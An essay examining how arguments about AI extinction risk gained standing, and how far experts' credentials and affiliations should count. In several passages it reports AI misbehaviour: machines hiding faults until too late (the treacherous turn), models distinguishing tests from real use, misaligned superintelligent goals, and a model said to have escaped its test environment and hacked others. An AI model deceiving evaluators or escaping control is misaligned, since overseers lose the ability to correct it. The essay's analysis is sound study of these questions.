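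- Engineers will make AI safe as they develop it. Nobody could have made jet engines safe before anyone had built one.

LeCun's first reason was the easiest to test, and later events have contradicted at least part of it. By September 2026 language models could clearly prove interesting theorems. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers conceded this with some regret, because his own group had been trying to do it another way. LeCun may still be right about the physical world. His second reason does not answer people who think a machine would seek control, even without an inherited drive, because control helps with its task. The comparison with jet engines assumes that the early failures will be small enough to learn from, whereas Bostrom worried that a capable machine might hide its faults until it was too late to correct them.

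Meta had a commercial interest in light regulation, so listeners could discount what LeCun said as its chief scientist. He held the same view after leaving Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, which suggests that his employer's interest was not the main cause. In June 2023, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Max Tegmark before a paying audience in Toronto. About two-thirds of the audience thought AI research posed an existential threat before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards.

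Two of the three 2018 Turing laureates were therefore worried, and one was not. Richard Sutton, a Canadian pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, won the same award in 2024. His view is closer to Hans Moravec's. "Biological extinction, that's not the point," he told Jacobin, arguing that human understanding could continue "without meat humans". Sutton accepts that much of what Hinton fears might happen but disagrees that it would be so bad, a judgment on which his Turing Award gives him no special authority.

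Bengio also faced disagreement from within Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. Lajoie and Sridhar, both core members, responded to the warnings of May 2023 in the magazine *Noema*. With two colleagues, they argued that stressing extinction could keep people from dealing with AI's present harms. They also doubted that AI would compete with humanity to the death, since it depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs. This argument is strong for the AI of 2023 but weakens as robots take over more of this work.

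Some well-known dissenters now come from outside AI. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Steven Pinker, an eminent Harvard psychologist, separates "AI safety", which he takes seriously, from "AI doom". Brooks's objection to Hawking, that he worked outside AI, would apply to Pinker too.

### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause for six months before training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It also asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" (quoted by Brookings). Bengio's signature appeared near the top, but no laboratory paused. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the proposal was too modest. He wrote in *Time* that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions.

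On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a small non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hinton and Bengio came first among several hundred signatories, followed by the heads of the three leading laboratories: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

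The 2015 open letter had won wide support by leaving extinction out. The new statement dealt only with extinction, but it left out almost everything on which the signatories might have disagreed. People could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 50 percent, and it did not ask anyone to stop building AI. The signatures are good evidence that many leading researchers and executives thought the danger deserved attention, but little evidence of how likely they thought it was.

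The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They observed that extinction risk "went mainstream" that year, with mentions from Downing Street and the White House. In their view, the history of technology suggests that the worst risks come from the people who control it, and several of those people had just signed the statement.

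In October 2024 Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, for discoveries that made it possible for neural networks to learn. Hassabis won a share of the chemistry prize the next day, for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins. Hinton warned in his Nobel banquet speech that nobody knew whether people could stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves. The Nobel committee had honoured work from the 1980s and had not considered whether he was right about extinction, but newspapers now nearly always introduced him as a Nobel laureate.

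The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did the physicist Frank Wilczek, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. They had said in 2023 that preventing extinction should be a priority, which committed them to very little, but the ban would have covered what their companies were trying to build.

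### Suspicion of the companies' warnings

Executives can benefit from saying their own product might kill everyone, even though they seem to be speaking against their interests, which usually makes a witness more believable. Investors may take the warning as a sign that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and it may lead to rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

The science writer Philip Ball takes the suspicion furthest in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he says that the AI industry itself imposed the story of human extinction. If he means that the industry invented the story, the history does not support him, because the story is older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He has a better case if he means that the companies made it famous, since far more people have heard of Altman than ever read the Extropians' email list.

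Some of the criticism now comes from Oxford, where Bostrom's institute did much to make the subject respectable. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI's existential crisis*, a comment on the university's website, argue that the public "funds and fuels" AI and should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of existential risk. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter are professors at the Oxford Internet Institute who work on data ethics and regulation. One can agree with them whether or not the risk is real, because the companies are either exaggerating a small risk or exposing the public to a large one that it helps pay for.

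### Government institutes and laboratory staff

In November 2023 the British government invited 28 countries and the European Union to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The governments asked Bengio to lead an international review of the science. The first full *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, with nearly a hundred contributors and an advisory panel whose members came from 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026.

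The reports are much more cautious than their chairman. They make no policy recommendations, and they treat loss of control as one danger alongside fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons and unemployment. According to the first edition, some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but serious enough to need attention. According to the second, existing systems could not yet escape human control, but it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model would need that ability for what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, and he had no example of it in 2014.

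A review like this is better evidence of expert opinion than an open letter. The contributors had to agree on hundreds of specific claims and cite research for them, and governments that disagreed about a great deal had nominated the panel. But the review gives the argument about extinction much less support than an open letter does. People who cite Bengio's chairmanship as proof that governments share his fears are claiming more than the text supports.

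Britain also opened a government institute in 2023 to test advanced models, in some cases before their release. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked in Allan Dafoe's team at Oxford. The United States set up a similar body and appointed Paul Christiano to head its safety work. Much of the expertise in these institutes therefore came from the older network, but their researchers could run experiments on real models, which nobody at Oxford could have done in 2005.

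Staff at AI companies have a different kind of authority, because they see models before anyone else. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had once worked at FHI, resigned from OpenAI and said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public without losing money or facing retaliation. In July 2026, BetaKit reports, employees of the leading companies called for the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development. That September, according to Tom's Hardware, a safety researcher who was leaving Anthropic estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, thought it could happen within ten years, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

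AI safety researchers know things that outsiders don't, but an outsider often cannot tell which of their claims rest on that knowledge. Their position is a good reason to listen when they describe what a model did in a test. Seeing an unreleased model helps them much less in estimating the chance of human extinction within ten years, because that requires a judgement about the whole world. Safety teams also attract people who were already worried about AI.

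### Tsimerman and the mathematicians

Jacob Tsimerman had been interested in AI risk for some time before he won the Fields Medal. In 2025 he and Andrew Critch published "A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence", which classifies ways AI might kill all or nearly all of humanity. Some begin with people using AI to kill, and others with AI escaping human control. Critch, a mathematician at Berkeley, had earlier worked at MIRI, so Tsimerman, one of the most eminent newcomers to the subject, wrote his first paper on it with someone from Yudkowsky's circle.

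Tsimerman said in July 2026 that the best place to work on safety was inside an AI laboratory and that he would go to OpenAI. *Zukunft der Mathematik*, a report in the German science magazine Spektrum, describes harsh criticism of the decision. By early September he was announcing his independent Mathematical AI Safety Institute. The institute will be in the San Francisco Bay Area and will hold its first full research semester in January 2027, with seminars and working groups like those of a mathematics department.

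Tsimerman told Be Giant that "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence", and that mathematicians are comfortable working on problems whose answers they do not know. He wants to find a way to work out what a neural network has learned by examining the enormous list of numbers inside it. He also said the institute would be "thrilled to be scooped". It is too early to judge his approach by its results. People from cryptography and other fields founded another new organisation outside the universities, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI). They point out that tests can find failures but cannot prove that none remain, and they want to design systems with guarantees that researchers can analyse beforehand. Karnofsky's 2012 warning applies to them, since cryptographers' proofs sometimes turn out to be wrong.

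Two letters from mathematicians appeared within a week that September and are easy to confuse. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Howlett explains in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the medallists feared the "mass production" of proofs would damage a culture whose purpose is human understanding. They linked this to wider problems with AI in science and society, but they were not warning of extinction. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) reports that more than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but their signatures should not be counted as evidence that they fear AI will kill everyone.

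Neither Tsimerman nor Gowers signed the declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that mathematics was in crisis but disliked the suggestion that understanding is the proper aim and solving problems only a means to it. Many mathematicians, including him, see understanding more as a means to solving problems. He hoped readers would not dismiss him for his connections, so he also disclosed that OpenAI had given him free access to its models but had never paid him.

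The second letter was about existential risk. Forty-two mathematicians, all fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, on 16 September. In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* they expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and stated that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. They wanted the society to declare an emergency, and almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day (Times Higher Education, *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'*, 2026). Two months later, in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, Luckhurst (2026) wondered whether a conference was the response the signatories wanted.

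In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, the Oxford mathematician Ben Green (2026) explained why the signatories' independence mattered. He expected readers to ask whether the warnings were just hype from AI companies, and answered that mathematicians could see the speed of progress for themselves. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, supported the letter and published Green's post on his own blog, but was ineligible to be an original signatory because of his work with AI companies.

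Green's answer is good but limited. Mathematicians know better than almost anyone how hard a theorem is, so they can judge how quickly AI has improved at proving theorems. But number theory gives them little help in judging whether people could control a much more capable machine. The signatories were also watching AI overtake them at work they loved, and a sceptic may suspect that this loss contributed to their alarm about humanity, though they could still be right about the risk even if it did.

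### Gowers reconsiders

Gowers had resisted thinking about extinction. In an October 2026 essay, he compared this to his refusal to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. He wondered how he could face his one-year-old grandson if he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance of AI killing everyone within five years and didn't try hard to prevent it. Until recently he had worried more about climate change.

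He sorts arguments into layers: first the objections that occur to people immediately, then the usual replies, then the answers to those replies, and so on. It annoys him when people who deny climate change repeat a first-layer objection whose reply they could find in seconds. He then noticed he had been doing the same with AI. He asks only that anyone who dismisses the danger know the replies and have an answer to them, and does not tell readers how worried to be.

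Gowers also argues for Tsimerman's institute. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true figure could be a thousand times smaller, but that would still save about 8,000 lives on average, enough to justify a small institute. Tsimerman thinks that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more good than better theory, especially in the short term.

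Gowers, a Fields medallist, first meant to write about Critch and Tsimerman's paper. Then, at a conference dinner, Jessica Wang, another mathematician who had moved into AI safety, gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky, who never went to university, wrote the book with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Gowers read it within 24 hours, found it better than its reviews had led him to expect, and turned his essay into a response to it.

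Yudkowsky and Soares reason roughly as follows:

1. Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals. They train it, and training strengthens whatever happens to produce good results.
2. The AI may end up wanting things that went with success in training but differ from what its makers intended. Evolution favoured people who had many children and gave them a taste for sugar, and their descendants invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners.
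3. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have better uses for the Earth's matter and energy than keeping people alive.
4. People would get no second attempt.

They conclude that governments should stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. UnHerd repeats their comparison with chimpanzees, which humans have nearly driven to extinction without meaning to. Much of the argument depends on the second step, and the comparison with evolution is imperfect because engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, test a model and train it again. Their best reply is that engineers still cannot read a model's goals from its connections, so they may not know what to correct. That is a good reason for serious concern, but it falls well short of justifying the certainty in the title.

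### The Extropians are still arguing

Yudkowsky has no more credentials than he had in 2000, but he has a far larger audience. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he and Soares met the US senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026. It also profiles John Sherman, a television producer from Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's article in *Time* and now runs a group that campaigns on the danger of AI.

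Other people in the field want to protect the standing they have gained. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that expert credibility is among the AI safety community's strongest assets and that a badly run popular movement could ruin it. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement but parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words.

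On 9 January 2026 four regulars of the old email list, Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky, debated the future of AI online. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a self-declared transhumanist who sides with More, says it felt like a revival. Vita-More, a designer and longtime transhumanist, said they had known each other for decades but were "not aligned". More stressed the danger of not building superhuman AI, which might save everyone now alive from dying of old age. Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb the data centres of any country that broke it. The others preferred several imperfect layers of protection, so that one might catch what another missed.

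Mindplex also reports that Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he might have invented the paperclip example that Bostrom made famous. The debate is evidence that Extropianism did not simply lead to fear of AI. More and Yudkowsky belonged to the same movement and argued on the same mailing list, yet they still disagree about almost every important question on AI risk.

### Replaced, promoted or joined

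The table compares five people from each of four dates. Nobody collected signatures in 2008, so the first group comes from the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*: its two editors, the writer of its foreword and two contributors who were then debating superhuman AI on FHI's blog. The 2015 and 2023 groups are each the first five signatories, and the last group is a selection of prominent signatories.

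| List | Name | Post at the time | Field | Transhumanist past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, book on catastrophic risks | Nick Bostrom | Director of FHI, Oxford | Philosophy | Co-founded the World Transhumanist Association |
| | Milan Ćirković | Belgrade observatory | Astronomy | Had written for the movement's journal |
| | Martin Rees | Cambridge professor, president of the Royal Society | Astronomy | None known |
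| | Robin Hanson | George Mason University | Economics | Extropian |
| | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute | Self-taught in AI | Extropian |
| 2015, "robust and beneficial" letter | Stuart Russell | Berkeley professor | Computer science | None known |
| | Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State professor, president of the AAAI | Computer science | None known |
| | Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Computer science | None known |
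| | Bart Selman | Cornell professor | Computer science | None known |
| | Francesca Rossi | Padua professor | Computer science | None known |
| 2023, extinction statement | Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, Toronto | Computer science | None known |
| | Yoshua Bengio | Montreal professor | Computer science | None known |
| | Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | Computer science and neuroscience | None known |
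| | Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | Business | Not in the movement, but once paid to join a waiting list for brain preservation |
| | Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | Physics and AI | None known |
| 2025, superintelligence statement | Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, Toronto, Nobel laureate | Computer science | None known |
| | Yoshua Bengio | Montreal professor | Computer science | None known |
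| | Stuart Russell | Berkeley professor | Computer science | None known |
| | Steve Wozniak | Co-founder of Apple | Engineering | None known |
| | Steve Bannon | Broadcaster, former White House strategist | Politics | Outspoken opponent of transhumanism |

Four of the five people in the first group had a transhumanist past, and hardly anyone in the later groups did. The contrast is real but smaller than the table suggests. Most contributors to the 2008 book were not transhumanists, though most of them wrote about comets, volcanoes or disease. The 2015 signatories had not said AI might cause extinction, and Dietterich later refused to take part in a survey because he thought it promoted that idea.

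Organisers also chose whom to approach and whose names to put first. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety wanted to persuade the public, so they led with people the public would respect. Bostrom signed the 2015 letter and Jaan Tallinn signed the 2023 statement, but their names came lower down. Five names from further down each list would show more continuity. The lists are better evidence of whom the organisers could recruit, which changed greatly, than of who was doing most of the arguing.

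The early speakers Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Sandberg still write and speak about superintelligence alongside the newcomers, and Wilczek, who contributed to the 2008 book, signed the 2025 statement. Bostrom became an Oxford professor, although he no longer has a university post, and Sandberg spent 18 years as an Oxford researcher. Yudkowsky never gained an academic title. Russell, Hinton, Bengio and Tsimerman, by contrast, were already eminent when they began to warn of extinction.

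Mostly, eminent people joined a smaller existing group, and not all of them did so independently. Hinton had heard the argument from Bostrom, Tsimerman wrote with a former member of MIRI's staff, and Gowers built his essay around Yudkowsky's book. They added their own evidence of how fast machines were improving. Some of them had designed the networks, and others were mathematicians whose problems the networks had begun to solve.

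## How far affiliation changes judgements, and how far it should

The organisers of the 2015 and 2023 letters put respected names at the top because they expected readers to care who had signed. Researchers have tested whether authorship similarly matters to academic referees by showing them work under different names and affiliations.

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, took one article from each of 12 well-known journals, all by psychologists in prestigious American departments. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmission. Nine articles went through review, and the journals rejected eight, often for "serious methodological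 flaws".

The result is famous but weaker than it looks. These journals rejected about 80 percent of what they received, so nine ordinary submissions would get at least eight rejections about 44 percent of the time. The nine articles were not ordinary submissions, since the same journals had already accepted them. But the reviewers may have been inconsistent, and there was no comparison group of articles resubmitted under their original names.

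A computer science conference on web search later ran a much better test. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly split the reviewers into two groups and showed only one group the authors' names and affiliations. Two reviewers from each group assessed each of the 500 papers. Reviewers who saw this information were more likely to recommend papers by a famous author (1.63 times the odds) or from a top university (1.58) or a top company (2.10). If a paper had a 30 percent chance of a favourable review, a top university would raise it to about 40 percent and a top company to about 47 percent. Two of the three researchers worked at Google, one of the companies that benefited.

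Those figures may be too high. Tomkins and colleagues controlled for quality using the scores of the reviewers who could not see names. But any two of those reviewers agreed only loosely (a correlation of 0.38), so their scores were a rough measure of quality. If papers from top companies are somewhat better, a company's name will seem to help even when reviewers ignore it, because it is associated with quality that the scores missed.

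*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using a single paper, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. A finance journal invited more than 3,300 people to review it. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither. Of those who saw Inoua's name, 65 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 23 percent of those who saw Smith's. The share who wanted to accept the paper at once or after minor changes was 10 percent with Inoua's name and 59 percent with Smith's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought the data supported the conclusions better.

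This is a very large effect, but Smith and Inoua worked at the same university, so Huber's team measured the effect of an author's fame. The effect of a university's prestige may be much smaller. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate a short summary of a paper, and changed only the authors' university and country. Any average difference was probably less than a third of a point on a 16-point scale. Two of the 36 comparisons were statistically significant, and in one of those the less prestigious university did better.

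Nielsen and colleagues point out that their volunteers had nothing at stake and had agreed to read the summary carefully. Outside an experiment, people may use an author's affiliation to decide whether to read something at all.

### Who persuades the public

Referees are specialists, but most people who have heard that AI might kill everyone heard it through the media. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make such risks better known, describes a test of ten groups of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century, read or watched one news item or video, then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Nobody saw an unrelated item for comparison, so the rise may partly reflect participants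 giving the answers they thought the surveyors wanted.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. An article in *Time* by Yudkowsky, who has no degree, raised the average estimate by 11 percentage points, compared with 9 for a CNN interview with the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and about 4 for a Fox News article about the Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

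The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, since far more participants trusted *Time* and CNN than Fox. That can't be the whole explanation, because another *Time* article, co-written by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, raised the estimate by only about 4 points. Yudkowsky had told readers to expect everyone on Earth to die, which probably mattered more than his qualifications or the magazine's reputation. But each group had only 50 people, so the exact ranking means little.

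Warnings from famous people sometimes fail to persuade. The research firm Engagious held focus groups with American liberals and conservatives in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Many participants were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them. The firm also changed other parts of the script and gives no figures, but participants evidently found the incident more believable than the executives' warnings.

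A scientist's title may not help much either. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans think less well of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubt AI scientists' prudence. When *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective.

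### What carries over to Oxford

The experiments make it likely that Oxford's name helped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) with some readers, but they give no reliable figure for how much. The effect of a university's name ranges from almost nothing in Nielsen's study to an odds ratio of 1.58 at the web-search conference. In both studies, specialists judged ordinary work in their own subjects. A minister reading about superintelligence has much less to go on than a referee and so may rely more on the university's name, but none of these experiments tested this.

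Some evidence suggests that names also affect which papers reviewers choose to read. At the conference, reviewers who saw the authors' names were slightly more likely to choose papers from top universities (the odds were 1.13 times as high). In Huber's experiment, 38.5 percent of those who replied agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 30.7 percent when it named nobody. Naming Inoua made no significant difference. A famous name may therefore attract a modest number of extra readers, while an unknown one may lose few. Nick Bostrom was not famous in 2005, so Oxford's name probably attracted fewer readers to his work than Smith's name would have.

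All these experiments also kept the subject the same and changed only the name. FHI's difficulty was its subject, which was in what Huw Price calls a reputation trap. A prestigious affiliation might make a disreputable subject respectable, or the subject might damage the institution's reputation, and an experiment on finance papers cannot show which is more likely. Comparing FHI with Yudkowsky's institute doesn't help much either, because the two also differed in their staff, writing style and choice of topics.

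### Goldman's tests and Ballantyne's trespassers

Even if affiliation influences people, they may be wrong to let it. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who cannot follow a technical dispute might still choose sensibly between two experts. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- **Arguments:** how well each expert makes a case and answers the other's objections.
- **Agreement:** how many other experts take the same side.
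- **Appraisal:** what people who are able to judge experts think of them, including the universities that award degrees and posts.
- **Interests:** what each expert stands to gain, and other sources of bias.
- **Record:** how often each expert has been right before.

Affiliation is one form of appraisal, so on Goldman's account it deserves some weight but can't settle a dispute alone. He thought a person's track record might be the novice's best evidence, because a novice can often check it. For example, anyone can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by watching the sky on the day, even though few people could calculate the date themselves.

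Credentials can also encourage people to judge questions outside their own field, which the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne called "epistemic trespassing" in a 2019 paper. Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry, later insisted that large doses of vitamin C prevent colds, but medical trials did not support this. Ballantyne also noticed that many important questions belong to several fields, so an expert on one part of a question may be trespassing on the rest.

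Whether AI could cause human extinction is a question of this kind. The answer depends on how machines learn, whether intelligence leads to good goals, how companies and governments behave, and how people would respond to an attack. The table applies both philosophers' ideas to three people who have spoken about the question.

| Speaker | Where training helps | Where the speaker trespasses | Relevant record | Possible bias |
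|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Whether a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal | How fast machines will improve | Feared nanorobots that have not appeared, but foresaw that models might behave differently in tests | Led an institute that studied the danger |
| Stephen Hawking, physicist | Mathematics, and the physical limits of machines | How AI systems learn, and how people will use them | None in AI | No obvious financial interest |
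| Geoffrey Hinton, machine-learning researcher | How neural networks learn, and how capable they may become | Economics and politics | Right about neural networks when many colleagues doubted them, but wrong about radiologists | Gained fame from the technology he now warns against |

Hawking was the most famous of the three and had the least relevant expertise. His support was a reason to look at the argument, since he was unlikely to endorse obvious nonsense, but it added little to what Russell, his co-author in 2014, could say. Hinton is the best source on how capable the machines may become. Readers can follow Bostrom's reasoning about whether the machines' goals will be dangerous for themselves, and hardly need to consider his job. They can therefore trust different people on different steps of the argument, and should be most cautious about a single estimate of the chance of extinction,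 because it depends on every step.

Speaking outside one's expertise is sometimes justified. If only people with expertise in every relevant field could speak about extinction, nobody could, including those who dismiss the danger. An outsider can also learn the field. Max Tegmark was a cosmologist when he helped found the Future of Life Institute, and later did machine-learning research at MIT.

Price describes a case in which the experts' knowledge fitted the question almost exactly. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold could make the rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about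 1 in 100. Boisjoly was warning about a part he knew, whereas AI researchers are warning about machines that nobody has built yet, so their expertise fits the question less closely, as Price accepts.

In 2023 Price also criticised the journal *Nature* for an editorial telling people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday", arguing that its editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure. He holds people who dismiss a catastrophic risk to a higher standard of proof than people who warn of it. That makes sense for deciding when to take precautions, but someone deciding only what to believe should judge Hinton and Yann LeCun by the same standard.

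### How much endorsements add: an illustration

Goldman warned that agreement among experts provides little evidence when they merely follow one another. If a thousand devoted followers agree with their guru, their agreement is no better evidence than his opinion alone.

If 2 percent of 10,000 alarming warnings are sound, then 200 are sound and 9,800 are unsound. A careful expert who endorses 60 percent of the sound warnings and 20 percent of the unsound ones is three times as likely to endorse a warning if it is sound.

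1. **One endorsement.** The expert endorses 120 sound warnings and 1,960 unsound ones. The chance that an endorsed warning is sound is 120 ÷ 2,080, or about 6 percent.
2. **Two independent endorsements.** A second expert, equally careful, checks those 2,080 warnings without knowing what the first one thought. The second expert endorses 72 of the sound ones and 392 of the unsound ones, so the chance rises to 72 ÷ 464, or about 16 percent.
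3. **An expert and a follower.** The second person endorses whatever the first one does. There are still 120 sound warnings and 1,960 unsound ones, and the chance stays at about 6 percent.
4. **A partial follower.** The second person copies the first half the time and checks independently the other half. The chance is then about 7.5 percent, much closer to the result for a follower than to the result for an independent expert.
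5. **A disagreement.** The second expert checks independently and declines to endorse the warning. The chance falls to about 3 percent.

The same formula covers every case. If *p* is the starting probability and *k* is how many times likelier the evidence is when the warning is sound, then

new odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × *k*

An independent endorsement has a *k* of 3, a pure follower's endorsement has a *k* of 1, and an independent refusal has a *k* of one half. An organiser who asks only people likely to sign leaves out the refusals, so readers who count the names will overestimate the support.

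A university's *k* depends on how readily it would have employed the same scholars if they were wrong. Oxford hired its scholars for their competence rather than their conclusions, so an Oxford affiliation should have a *k* only slightly above 1 for the claim that AI threatens humanity.

People who learned the argument from someone else are not necessarily followers. Hinton had heard it from Bostrom by 2015 but spoke up only in 2023, and a follower would have done so sooner. His support is fairly independent evidence about how capable AI may become, but much less independent evidence about its goals.

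### Four explanations of the rise

Even if affiliation deserves little weight as evidence, it may be why people started to listen. There are at least three other possible explanations, and each explanation predicts that the argument gained standing at a different time.

| Explanation | When standing should rise | Events that fit | Events that conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Gradually after 2005 and 2012, with a setback after 2024 | Oxford's conferences from 2008, and Bostrom's book in 2014 | The largest public rise came after 2022, and interest kept growing after FHI closed |
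| Donors | Soon after large gifts, with a setback when money disappears | Technical research grew after Musk's gift in 2015 | Public attention grew quickly just after Sam Bankman-Fried's collapse in November 2022 |
| Famous endorsers | Immediately after eminent people speak | Attention from governments after the extinction statement of May 2023 | Turing, Wiener, Joy and Rees spoke earlier, and no field followed |
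| Progress of AI | After visible advances | Hinton and Bengio spoke up after ChatGPT, and mathematicians after AI's proofs in 2026 | Yudkowsky's institute and FHI both began when AI could do little |

The best dated figures on public awareness of AI risk come from the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The Observatory asked samples of about 300 Americans to name three things that might cause human extinction within a century, and counted those who mentioned AI without prompting.

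| Survey | Share who named AI | Main events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | (ChatGPT had come out on 30 November) |
| April 2023 | 12% | GPT-4, and the letter asking for a six-month pause |
| April 2024 | 15% | Hinton's departure from Google, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit |
| December 2025 | 24% | FHI's closure, Hinton's Nobel Prize and the call to ban superintelligence |
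| Later in 2026 | 34% | Faster progress, and AI agents that hacked outside organisations |

The share rose by five points in the four months before Hinton left Google, then by only three in the year when he, Bengio and the heads of the leading laboratories warned of extinction. This counts against the idea that famous names made the difference, though the pause letter of March 2023 had famous signatories too. Samples of 300 are also too small to distinguish 12 percent from 15 percent with any confidence. The ten-point rise in 2026 is more reliable. The Observatory attributes it to faster progress and that summer's incidents, which agrees with what Engagious saw in its focus groups.

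These surveys began after ChatGPT appeared, so they can't show how much anyone knew before then. They also measure whether AI comes to mind as a danger, and academic standing may have changed differently. The expert surveys suggest it did, because machine-learning researchers gave the same median risk in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although more of them came to want safety research.

The rise in 2014 and 2015 is hard to attribute to any one cause. Bostrom's book, Hawking's article and Musk's money all arrived within nine months. AI had also advanced by then. In 2012 a neural network built by Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Any of these four developments could account for a rise at about that time.

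The causes also influenced one another. Cambridge's institute was partly the project of a donor, Jaan Tallinn, who helped found it after Yudkowsky's circle had convinced him of the danger. Hinton's authority counted for more in 2023 because the technology he had helped invent was suddenly in everyday use. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT brought more interest and investment in AI, which then raised concern about extinction, and events since 2022 have mostly followed that order.

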